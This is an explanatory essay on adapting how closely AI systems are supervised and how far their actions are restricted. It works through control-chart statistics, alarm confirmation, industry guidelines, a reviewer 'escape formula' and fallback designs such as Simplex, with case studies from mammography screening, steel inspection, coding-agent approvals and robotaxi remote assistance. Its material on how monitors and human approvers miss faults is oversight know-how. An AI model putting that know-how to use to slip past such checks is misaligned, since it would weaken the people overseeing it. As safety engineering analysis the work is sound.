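A day's sample exceeds the limit if it contains three or more bad parts. By the binomial formula, this happens on 1.4% of days with a healthy network and on only 7.8% of days with a network whose share of bad parts has doubled. The chart would take 13 days on average to react to the doubling, and by then about 260 bad welds would have gone to assembly instead of the usual 130.

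For small but lasting shifts, a cumulative sum works better than a limit on single readings. To watch for falling brightness, the monitor updates

*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(before) + (μ − reading)/σ − 0.5)

at every check and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 5. A single dark hour barely moves the sum, but a long run of slightly dark hours pushes it over the limit. With a second sum for rising brightness, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 465 checks, compared with once in 370 for the 3σ limit. It detects a lasting shift of one σ after about 10 checks, while the 3σ limit takes about 44.

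Limits also need to account for regular cycles in the readings. VDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), a draft volume from the German Association of the Automotive Industry, describes a weekly analysis of failures in cars on the road. Air conditioning parts fail more often in summer, so the system calculates an expected range that accounts for the season and flags only the weeks outside it. A camera under a skylight would similarly need limits that vary with the time of day.

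### Combining several signals

A station that tracks brightness, blur, camera distance, network uncertainty and equipment health has to combine five readings into one colour. Under a worst-value rule, it shows the worst colour of any signal. This prevents good readings from hiding a bad one, but it also makes false alarms more frequent. If each signal has a 1% chance of a false amber at each check, and these errors are independent, the station has a 4.9% chance of a false amber at each check and a 70% chance of at least one over 24 hourly checks.

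A weighted score has the opposite weakness, because high scores on some signals can offset a very low score on another. Suppose each signal gets a health score from 0 to 100, all five count equally, and green requires an average of 75. If the camera has moved far from its approved distance and scores 0 while the other four signals score 100, the average is 80 and the light stays green. The score also needs a rule for missing readings. If it averages only the readings that arrive, losing the worst signal raises the score.

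Designers can combine the two rules. Some conditions, such as missing images or a type of steel that is not on the approved list, are each enough to turn the light red. A score then covers the remaining signals, where several mild deviations together may matter more than any one alone.

### Waiting for confirmation

Suppose the station makes one overall check an hour, and each check has a 1% chance of a false amber. The chance of at least one false amber in a day is

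1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

If the light turns amber only after two bad checks in a row, the chance of a false amber from any pair of consecutive checks is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A day of 24 checks contains 23 such pairs, so the daily chance drops to about 0.2%. The average time between false ambers rises from about four days to about 14 months.

The drawback is delay, and its length depends on how visible the fault is. The table shows the average number of hourly checks between the start of a fault and amber, and adds a third rule that requires two of the last three checks to be bad.

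| | One bad check | Two in a row | Two of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check detects the fault with 95% probability | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Each check detects it with 50% probability | 2 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Each check detects it with 20% probability | 5 | 30 | 19 |
| Chance of a false amber per day | 21% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Waiting for a second bad check delays the warning by about an hour, or some 42 parts, when the fault is obvious. For a faint fault, it adds another 25 hours, during which the AI judges about 1,000 more parts. The two-of-three rule removes much of this delay and still keeps false ambers rare. A plant can also exempt severe readings from the wait, so a black image turns the light red immediately.

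These figures assume the checks are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of checks still give a false amber, but half of the false ambers carry over to the next check because they share a cause. The false ambers then come in clusters, so the daily chance of seeing one is about 12%, and the two-in-a-row rule reduces it only to about 6%. Confirming an amber with a different kind of signal, such as a light meter reading, would help more than checking the same pictures again.

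Averaging over a time window smooths out noise but also delays the response. A long window delays it most when the change is only just large enough to matter. For example, if amber begins below 110 and brightness falls suddenly from 130 to 90, a one-hour moving average takes half an hour to cross the limit, compared with 15 minutes for a fall to 50.

### Hysteresis and minimum time in a mode

The light can switch back and forth when readings stay near a threshold. Suppose it turns amber when the network marks more than 5% of its verdicts as uncertain, and the hourly figure varies around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each reading is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, so the light changes colour about 12 times a day. Every change could mean a new instruction for the inspector.

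Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter threshold for returning to green. If the station enters amber above 5% but returns to green only below 3%, just 2.3% of checks give a low enough reading, so the light stays amber for about 44 hours at a time. However, the station may remain in amber after conditions have become acceptable, and staff may start to treat amber as normal if it lasts most of the week.

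A minimum time in each mode also limits how often people have to take over and hand back control. This rule suits amber and red but not green, where it would let the AI keep passing parts after the monitor had found a fault. The system should always be able to move to a stricter mode immediately.

A good reading does not prove that the cause has gone. The images may look brighter because someone replaced the lamp, or because the line has switched to shinier steel. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make AI-driven robots dependable, recommends resuming only once the condition is resolved and authority renewed, and limiting repeated automatic recovery attempts. At the weld station, a third amber in one shift might lock the light until an engineer has looked at the camera.

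### What the colours mean on the factory floor

Factories used coloured lights long before they used AI. On a typical machine's signal tower, green means running, amber means idle and red means an error. In IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, yellow, or amber, means an abnormal condition. The operator may respond by monitoring, intervening or both, so the colour alone does not show which response is needed.

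Pre-control, a simple method for checking machined parts, ties its colours to specific actions. It divides the permitted range of a dimension, such as a shaft's diameter, into zones. The middle half is green, the quarter at each end is yellow, and everything outside the permitted range is red. During production, the operator measures two parts at a time. The machine keeps running if at least one part is green and neither is red. The operator stops it for adjustment after two yellows or a single red, and may resume normal production only after five green parts in a row. The method thus requires a second yellow to confirm a problem found by the first, and its condition for resuming production is stricter than its condition for continuing.

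That strictness causes false alarms. A well-centred process whose permitted range extends exactly 3σ to either side produces 86.6% green parts, 13.1% yellow and 0.3% red, so about 2.2% of checks stop the machine unnecessarily. After a stop, the first five parts are all green only 49% of the time, even though the machine is working properly.

No common standard defines green, amber and red for an AI system in operation. A colour may describe the paperwork about an AI instead of the conditions around it. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose that organisations continuously assess their claims about an AI, much as security teams monitor their defences. Their framework links each claim to a control and to evidence that the control works. It turns the evidence into pass or fail results and combines these into a status, or "posture", for the claim, the system and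 the whole organisation. The results go back to the people who govern the system.

At the weld station, one claim might be that an inspector re-examines one in twenty passed parts. If the inspection log shows one in forty, the claim fails, even if the images are perfect and the network is as accurate as ever. Every claim could also still hold when the lamp starts to fail. A plant that displays both kinds of status as coloured lights needs to label them clearly, because different people have to respond to each, in different ways. Lupo and colleagues tested their framework against a benchmark they designed themselves and applied it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, so its value on a production line is still unknown.

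### The German car industry's draft volume

VDA's draft is the most detailed of these documents on AI in factory quality work. It is a non-binding recommendation that excludes AI in vehicle functions, so it covers a camera that inspects car parts but not one that helps steer the car. VDA QMC (2026), the association's quality management centre, reported in June that the draft was open for comment until the end of that month and that it expected the final version in the fourth quarter.

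Under the draft, a company first assigns its AI system to a risk class from AIQM-1 (low) to AIQM-3 (high). It rates seven kinds of risk: AI regulation, data protection, bias, transparency, financial loss, reputation, and product characteristics. The highest rating sets the class for the whole project. A weld critical to the car's safety would put the station in AIQM-3. So would a network whose important decisions people largely cannot trace, even if it only looked for scratches on trim. Many neural networks could end up in the top class for this reason alone.

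The class determines which forms of monitoring the company has to assess:

| Requirement | AIQM-1 | AIQM-2 | AIQM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating concept, including escalation, contingency and monitoring plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of data and AI outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of performance in the live runtime environment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change management and a retraining procedure | No | Yes | Yes |
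| Monitoring of model quality | No | No | Yes |

VDA asks for metrics, target values and ways to correct deviations, but lets the company set the numbers and does not assign colours to them. An AIQM-2 system does not need separate monitoring of model quality, which is a weak point because the other forms of monitoring can miss concept drift. VDA does recommend that companies also consider the requirements for higher classes. Failing a requirement does not automatically rule a system out, and the company may accept the remaining risk or reduce it in some other way.

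VDA suggests three categories for analyzing failures in the field, which resemble a traffic light: "observe", "investigate further" and "act immediately". All three describe what people do with a finding, and the responsible department decides.

Some of the draft's checks apply to single outputs. In one example, an AI identifies which variant of a structural strut is installed in a car. Before accepting the answer, the process compares the strut's position with that of a fixed feature such as a screw. If the reference features are out of place or hidden, the answer counts as uncertain and a person checks it. An unexpected size, shape or colour also triggers an additional check. The AI can also classify the top, middle and connecting areas separately, and the result counts as uncertain if those classifications disagree.

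Most of these checks do not rely on the network's own confidence, but they are not fully independent. The three areas come from one photograph, so a shadow across the whole strut could cause the same error in all three classifications. Sending one uncertain part to a person does not change the rules for the next part. To change modes based on these checks, the plant would have to count the uncertain parts and, for example, turn the light amber when their share exceeds its control limit.

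VDA uses the term "guard rails" for both thresholds and limits on the AI's role. In its examples on process control and maintenance, guard rails are thresholds, such as limits on a prediction interval or on the variation of an input. In its examples on audits and risk analysis, they are limits on the AI's role, such as a rule that it only makes suggestions and a person makes every decision. Crossing a threshold means that a measurement has changed, while removing a limit on the AI's role enlarges *A*, the set of things the AI may do.

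The draft also sorts changes to an AI system into three classes. Class A covers minor changes, such as clearer wording, which generally need only documentation and a brief review by a second person. Class B changes affect how the system works but not its role, and they require tests and an expert review. Class C changes alter the AI's role or risk profile, so the company treats the result as a new system version that needs new approval.

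The class boundaries differ between the examples. For process control, retraining a model is class A, adjusting a threshold is class B, and changing the type of model or its area of use is class C. For optical inspection, changes to the model or its evaluation logic are class A, although the company must prove the system's capability again if the changes affect the test result. Moving the weld station's amber limit could therefore be class A or class B, depending on which example the plant follows.

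In an example about customer complaints, the AI had previously only drafted text and found similar cases, so letting it evaluate causes is a class C change. Adding a new automatic stop is also class C, even though a stop restricts the system. On that reading, a plant that adds a red mode to an approved station needs a new approval for the rule. But the classes concern changes to the system's design, so switching between modes the plant has already approved would not count as a change each time.

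### Japan's guidelines

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) takes a similar approach in its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, first published in 2020. The guideline sets three levels of requirements for one of the qualities it covers, which is whether a system stays as good in operation as it was at launch. At the lowest level, developers plan how to respond to failures that a changing environment might cause. At the middle level, they also monitor the running system for worse performance and wrong judgements. The highest level adds an organisation that can sustain the monitoring. A system at this level that keeps learning in operation must also check each update before using it and suspend updates that lower quality.

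Japanese authorities applied this scheme to refineries and chemical plants in their *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, also first issued in 2020. The guidelines consider uses such as estimating the thickness of pipe walls. As with VDA's classes, engineers choose the level before operation, based on the possible consequences of an error. The light can therefore stay green all year for a system at the highest level, or turn red for one at the lowest.

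### Specifying a monitored condition

A colour is of little use if the response comes too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five things to specify for every condition that a monitor tracks. For brightness at the weld station, they might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The images are as bright as those used in the approval tests |
| Signal | Average brightness, updated every 10 minutes |
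| Threshold | Below 110 in two updates in a row |
| Response and deadline | Within 5 minutes, the AI's "pass" no longer counts and staff hold all parts from the last 20 minutes |
| Responsible authority | The shift's quality lead confirms the fault and decides when it is resolved |

The deadline depends on where the parts go next. Two updates take 20 minutes, during which about 14 parts leave the station. If the next step welds a cover over the joint 30 minutes after inspection, the plant has 10 minutes left to find and hold the first of those parts. If the cover goes on after 15 minutes, this monitor cannot protect those parts, however quickly people react, and the plant needs faster updates or a buffer between the two stations.

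VDA's monitoring requirements cover part of this list. VDA requires metrics, target values and corrective measures, and the operating concept adds the people responsible, but VDA does not require a deadline for each monitored condition.

The monitor can fail as well. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions gaps in coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds, service outages, and too many alerts for people to handle. It recommends specifying in advance what happens in such cases and keeping the most important protection on the machine, where it still works if a central service goes down. A display that keeps its last colour could stay green after the monitor crashed. The weld station's light should therefore turn amber or red if no new reading arrives within, say, 15 minutes.

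## Changing how closely the AI is watched

When the weld station turns amber, the plant can raise the supervision intensity *H* without changing the AI's scope *A*. Production continues, and nobody has to build a fallback. A short formula gives a first estimate of how many bad welds still get through.

### The escape formula

Let *D* be the number of defective items that reach the AI, and let *q* be its miss rate, the share of those defects that it wrongly passes. Let *s* be the share of passed items that a person rechecks, and *d* the share of missed defects that the person recognises when they see them. Then

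defects that escape = *D* × *q* × (1 − *s* × *d*)

The AI lets *D* × *q* defects through. The chance that someone rechecks and recognises any one of them is *s* × *d*.

Suppose 100 bad welds reach the station each day, the AI passes 10% of them, and the inspector recognises 80% of the bad welds they recheck. The table also shows what happens if the failing lamp doubles the AI's miss rate.

| Share of passed parts rechecked | Escapes per day, miss rate 10% | Escapes per day, miss rate 20% |
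|---|---|---|
| 5% (green) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 50% (amber) | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 65% | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In green mode, the recheck catches fewer than one in twenty of the bad welds that the AI passed. It mainly serves to estimate the error rate. In amber mode, the inspector does ten times as much work, yet 12 bad welds a day escape in poor light, compared with 9.6 in green mode under good light. To get back to 9.6, the plant would have to recheck 65% of passed parts. If the miss rate rises above 48%, even rechecking every part lets more bad welds through than green mode did before the lamp failed.

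The value of *d* has to be estimated from defects that the AI missed, which may be harder to see than bad welds in general. If the inspector works from the same dark photograph as the network, the failing lamp lowers *d* as well as raising *q*. An inspector who examines the part itself under a separate light avoids this problem.

### Four ways to check more

The share of outputs checked is the easiest setting to adjust. The formula assumes that the plant picks the parts at random. If it picks risky parts instead, *s* becomes the share of missed defects that are among the checked parts. At the original miss rate, checking a random 20% of parts leaves 8.4 escapes a day. If the 20% of parts with the darkest images contain 60% of the missed defects, checking those parts leaves only 5.2. The gain disappears if the AI's errors are mostly on bright images, but the plant's regular random sample would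 reveal that pattern.

Assigning more reviewers to each case raises *d*. Two inspectors who each recognise 80% of bad welds, and whose misses are independent, together recognise 96%. If both look at every passed part, escapes fall from 2.0 to 0.4 a day. But if working hours are fixed and there is no way to tell which parts are risky, it is better to spread the inspectors across all the parts. Checking every part once leaves 2.0 escapes a day, compared with 5.2 if half the parts are checked twice and the rest are not checked. Assuming that misses are independent is also optimistic. If the first inspector's misses are all pores beneath the surface, the second inspector will miss them too.

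Shortening the delay before review helps the plant recover bad parts before the next station covers the weld. Let *r* be the share of recognised defects that the plant can still recover. The formula then becomes *D* × *q* × (1 − *s* × *d* × *r*). If half of amber mode's findings come too late (*r* = 0.5), escapes at the original miss rate rise from 6.0 to 8.0 a day.

The plant can also reduce the number of systems each supervisor covers. That number has no term of its own in the formula, but it limits *s*, changes the delay, and may affect *d*.

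### Reviewer capacity

Suppose an inspector can do *c* checks an hour and covers *k* stations, each of which passes *n* parts an hour. The share they can recheck is at most

*s* ≤ *c* / (*k* × *n*)

At 42 parts an hour and one minute per check, an inspector could recheck every part from one station but only 48% of the parts from three. In green mode, three stations need about six minutes of checking an hour, and if one turns amber, the total rises to 25 minutes. If the lighting fails across the hall and all three turn amber, the total is 63 minutes an hour, which is more than one inspector can do. A staffing plan based on the assumption that stations turn amber independently would not cover this case.

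Queues form well before the inspector runs out of time. If parts arrive at random and the time per check varies widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as the average check time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the inspector's time in use. When checks average one minute, the average wait is about two minutes at 70% use, 9 minutes at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%. If parts have only 30 minutes before the next step, an inspector who seems to be working efficiently may already be finding some defects too late.

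An inspector who falls behind can speed up, but *d* may then fall. If they go from checking half of the parts to checking all of them, and *d* drops from 80% to 40% because they spend less time on each, *s* × *d* stays at 40%, so the plant is no better protected even though the inspector signs off on twice as many parts.

*d* can also fall when defects are rare. People who have looked at hundreds of good parts in a row come to expect another good one, and a better AI makes this worse because it leaves fewer defects to find. Suppose a new network halves the miss rate to 5%, but the inspector's detection rate falls from 80% to 60% because bad welds are rarer. With every part rechecked, two bad welds a day escape, as many as before the upgrade. These falls in *d* are illustrative, and their real size depends on the task, so a plant has to measure *d* under the load and defect rate it expects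 in amber mode.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

The strongest controlled evidence on varying the number of reviewers comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used an AI risk score to assign each scan to one reader or two. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers it found.

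Between April 2021 and December 2022, four screening sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. The readers could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the AI also marked suspicious areas. Readers were told to switch these marks on only at the end of their own reading. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, and a radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

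The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported this number after the follow-up period.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
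|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10 and went to two readers, and the number of readings fell by 44.2%. Screening still found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The additional cancers were mostly small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

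The interval-cancer result is more modest. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it was no more than 20% worse, and it passed. But the confidence interval includes both a substantial drop and a small rise, so the data don't establish the 12% reduction in later diagnoses claimed in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused illness.

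MASAI therefore shows that a programme can remove the second reader from most scans without detecting fewer cancers, if the remaining reader has this kind of help. It doesn't show that removing the reader is harmless by itself, because the AI group got the routing, the visible scores and the marks together. Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the visible scores to exploit the rarity effect. They wanted readers to expect few cancers among low-risk scans, and so raise fewer false alarms there, and to expect more among high-risk scans, and so miss fewer. The readers did not simply follow the AI. They were told to recall women whose scans fell in the highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

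The trial provides little evidence about conditions that change over time. Supervision varied from scan to scan under a fixed rule, with one version of the AI and one make of X-ray machine. The trial did not test what would happen if the machines aged or the population changed, or whether monitoring would detect a problem in time to restore double reading. The main outcome took two years of follow-up to measure, so it could not be used to trigger that switch. The closest the trial came to a mode change was unplanned, when software failures left 342 scans without an AI analysis and these went to standard double reading. This is a sensible fallback, but the group was too small to evaluate it.

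A software update can change how closely an AI is supervised even when the written rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would change which women get a second reader.

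The radiologists may change too. An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 participants found a 20% increase in cancer detection, compared with 29% for the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the difference, and growing trust would be less desirable if the AI were getting worse. According to ecancer, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called for continuous monitoring of how AI affects screening programmes and how those effects might vary over time.

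### Routing doubtful images in steel inspection

A plant usually cannot have a person look at every image, so industrial inspection needs a different arrangement. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), from Furtwangen University in Germany, describes a system that accepts most of its own classifications and sends the doubtful ones to an operator. R4VR stands for two rounds of reliability, validation and verification, one by the developer and one by the user. The researchers tested the system on a public set of steel surface photographs, which show either no defect or one of four types of defect.

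The system uses three kinds of evidence to find doubtful images:

- **Uncertainty.** One way to measure this is to run a network several times on the same image while randomly switching off some of its units. If the answers vary a lot, the image goes to a person.
- **Model diversity.** Two networks with different designs, each trained at first on a different half of the training images, classify every image. If they disagree, a person decides.
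- **Explanations.** A heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the network most. If the bright area lies away from the visible defect, the answer may be right for the wrong reason.

The first versions of the two networks were about 88% and 85% accurate. Uncertainty and disagreement flagged 1,665 test images, and the researchers found 67 more by examining the heat maps of the remaining images. This last step is laborious because someone has to compare each heat map with its image. The flagged images also suggested a cause, since about 34% of them had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of normal images. Retraining the networks on images with artificial variations raised their accuracy to about 97% and 98%. The researchers also added brightness limits for each type of defect.

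In the final test, the combined system classified about 96% of images correctly, and only six wrong classifications raised no warning. Four of these were good surfaces that the system called defective, so two defective parts, about 0.03% of the images, would have passed. These figures imply a test set of roughly 6,700 images with about 270 errors, and the warnings caught about 98% of those errors. An earlier version of the work, *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems* (Wiggerthale and Reich, 2025), reported that the system identified every wrong prediction automatically.

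In the escape formula, a catch rate of 98% is an estimate of *s* for the AI's errors. It doesn't measure *d*, because an error counts as dealt with once the image reaches a person. The paper doesn't give the share of images that the final system sent to people, though the first version had flagged about a quarter of the test set by the same estimate. Problems with these same test images had guided the retraining, so the system may perform worse on new images.

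The researchers did not run the system in a factory, and they acknowledge that it does not address long-term drift. They recommend that a person also check random images, for example once per shift. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) also combines system alerts with checks that inspectors start themselves. It is a position paper without measurements, but the combination is practical because inspectors who see only flagged images never see the mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

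This kind of routing makes supervision adaptive even without coloured modes. If the weld station's lamp fades, more images fall outside the brightness limits and more parts go to the inspector. The plant has to plan for the inspector's workload on days when half of the images are doubtful.

### How supervision of coding agents changes with experience

Outside controlled trials, people often adjust how closely they supervise an AI. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an observational study of this by the AI company Anthropic. It covers millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, including use of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for software developers. At the time, users had to approve each of Claude Code's actions by default, but they could switch to automatic approval.

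Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from reviewing each action to stepping in when they see a need. In the terms used for the weld station, they review a smaller share of actions beforehand and do more of their checking while the agent works. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

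These data record what people did but don't show whether their supervision improved. Experienced users may interrupt more because they notice more errors, or because they give the agent harder tasks on which it makes more errors. People who become experienced users may also differ from those who give up early. Anthropic notes that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit a preference for independence they already had.

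Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured detection directly. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and approve or refuse its commands. During each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command that the system would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

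Every command in this experiment went to a person, so *s* was 100%, but *d* was 13.6%. An inspector with that detection rate who rechecked every weld would miss, on average, 8.6 of the 10 defects the AI misses each day. An inspector who recognises 80% of bad welds could catch as many by checking a random 17% of parts.

The figure may not apply to other settings. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. The fall over a session is consistent with repeated approvals wearing down attention, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing individual approvals with an automated check.

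Anthropic's usage data suggest that what users are asked to approve also matters. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted. People may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, so the two rates do not measure how well users detect errors. Still, a supervisor with limited time might do better to review a few substantial decisions than hundreds of small ones.

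### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies rely on a small number of people to support many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. If all the vehicles were on the road, the agents could give each one an average of at most about 84 seconds of attention per hour.

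The ratio works because nobody watches the cars continuously. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo explains that a car contacts an agent when it meets an ambiguous situation. The agent usually answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. Meanwhile the car keeps driving, often resolves the question by itself, and may reject the advice. Supervision therefore rises and falls with the car's uncertainty, much as in the steel inspection system, so the car doesn't request help when it is wrong but has high confidence.

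How often the cars request help is unknown. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, and none disclosed the figure, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without it, the staffing ratio is hard to interpret, because the 84 seconds could be spent on eight ten-second requests an hour, or on one long request from each of a few cars while the rest need no help.

In one case from the same investigation, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had all given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The escape formula has no term for errors that human involvement introduces, because it assumes that a second look can only remove errors.

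Delay is another concern. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way transmission times of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. A person needs seconds to answer, so what the vehicle does while it waits probably matters more than transmission time. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, requires that a missing answer not affect the truck's safety. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

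A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led many Waymo cars to ask for help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the outage affected nearly a third of the city and put traffic lights out of action along major routes. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the Saturday of the outage, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, so the waiting cars added to the congestion.

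Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents who handle each car's request separately may struggle to clear a street, because the cars have to move in a particular order. Three weld stations that share a lighting circuit would put the same kind of sudden load on their inspector, although parts can wait on a bench without blocking traffic.

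During the outage, Waymo could not answer its cars' confirmation requests quickly enough. As the outage continued and city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, the company paused service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the outage, it set out to reduce the need for them by giving cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces supervision in the same conditions in which Waymo had been unable to keep up with requests. Whether that is safe depends on how often the cars misjudge a dark junction without help, and Waymo's account gives no error rate for the 7,000 crossings.

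## Changing what the AI is allowed to do

When Waymo told its cars to pull over and park during the San Francisco power cut, it went from adjusting supervision to reducing the AI's scope, *A*. A smaller scope protects people even when nobody is watching, because actions outside it cannot take effect. But a fallback has to do the work the AI no longer does, so the protection depends on how good the fallback is and whether it takes over in time.

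### Ways to narrow the scope

The plant could take a single action away from the AI at the weld station, so that it may still reject parts but not pass them. It could cap the force of a robot arm, or slow the line so that the camera can use a longer exposure. It could exclude one type of part, such as those made from thick sheet, and leave them to an inspector. It could replace the network with a simpler device, such as a laser gauge with fixed limits on the width of the weld. Finally, it could stop the line.

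Excluding a type of case from the AI's scope can take less labour than checking more of everything. In the example with the failing lamp, 100 bad welds a day reach the station and the AI passes 20 of them. Suppose thick sheet makes up 30% of all parts and has 30 of the bad welds, including 15 of the 20 that the AI passes. If the inspector judges all thick sheet from scratch and recognises 80% of its bad welds, 6 of the 30 escape. The AI still passes 5 bad welds in thin sheet, and the usual 5% recheck reduces these to 4.8. In total, 10.8 bad welds escape each day, compared with 12.0 if the inspector rechecks half of all passed parts. The inspector also looks at only about a third of the parts.

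The gain disappears if the fallback is no better than the AI on the excluded cases. If the 20 misses are spread evenly, the AI misses 6 bad welds in thick sheet, as many as the inspector would. Excluding thick sheet then leaves 19.4 escapes a day, more than the 19.2 with no change, because the inspector replaces the AI on those parts instead of checking its work.

Stopping is a safe response only if the system can enter a state in which doing nothing is safe, such as leaving a weld on a bench. An aircraft in flight has no such state. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. In Rushby's view, there was no truly safe way to fly the aircraft after that. Pilots are instructed to maintain pitch and thrust in that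 situation, and Rushby argues that automation could do this itself, or do better, instead of giving the crew a difficult problem without warning. However, designers could use such a last-resort mode as an excuse for weak normal automation, and it could trap the crew if it switched on by accident.

In Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), the safety engineer Mario Trapp describes a small passenger shuttle that stops whenever pedestrians come too close. In a crowd, this rule alone would keep it from ever starting again. Trapp suggests a second safety concept for when the shuttle is standing still. Under this concept, the shuttle would monitor whether the people around it are paying attention, move slowly into gaps and check that they are making way.

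### The Simplex architecture

In aviation, testing cannot prove an AI safe enough to operate without a fallback. Rushby explains that the rules allow no catastrophic failure in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which is about a billion flight hours, while manufacturers can test for only about 100,000. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another 100,000 is only about 50%, unless there is other evidence that the system has no faults.

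The Simplex architecture avoids the need to prove the AI safe by surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, in *RADICS*, describe a version for AI that works as follows:

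1. Sensors report the state of the system.
2. The AI controller and the fallback each propose an action.
3. A monitor calculates how far the system is from breaking a safety limit.
4. A decision module chooses the AI's action while there is enough distance, and the fallback's action when there is not.
5. When the system is far enough from the limit again, the decision module returns control to the AI.

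This mechanism changes *A*, the set of actions the AI may take. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose as constraining the AI's "operational authority", which lasts only while the supporting assumptions and safety conditions hold. Once the fallback takes over, *A* is empty, whether or not a person is watching.

The monitor can be much simpler than the AI because checking an action is easier than choosing one. This simplicity also allows strong claims about the whole system, according to theory Rushby developed with Bev Littlewood. Suppose the AI does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor contains a fault. Multiplying the two gives at most one failure in a million hours. The calculation assumes that a safe alternative exists whenever the monitor rejects the AI's action.

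### The recoverable set

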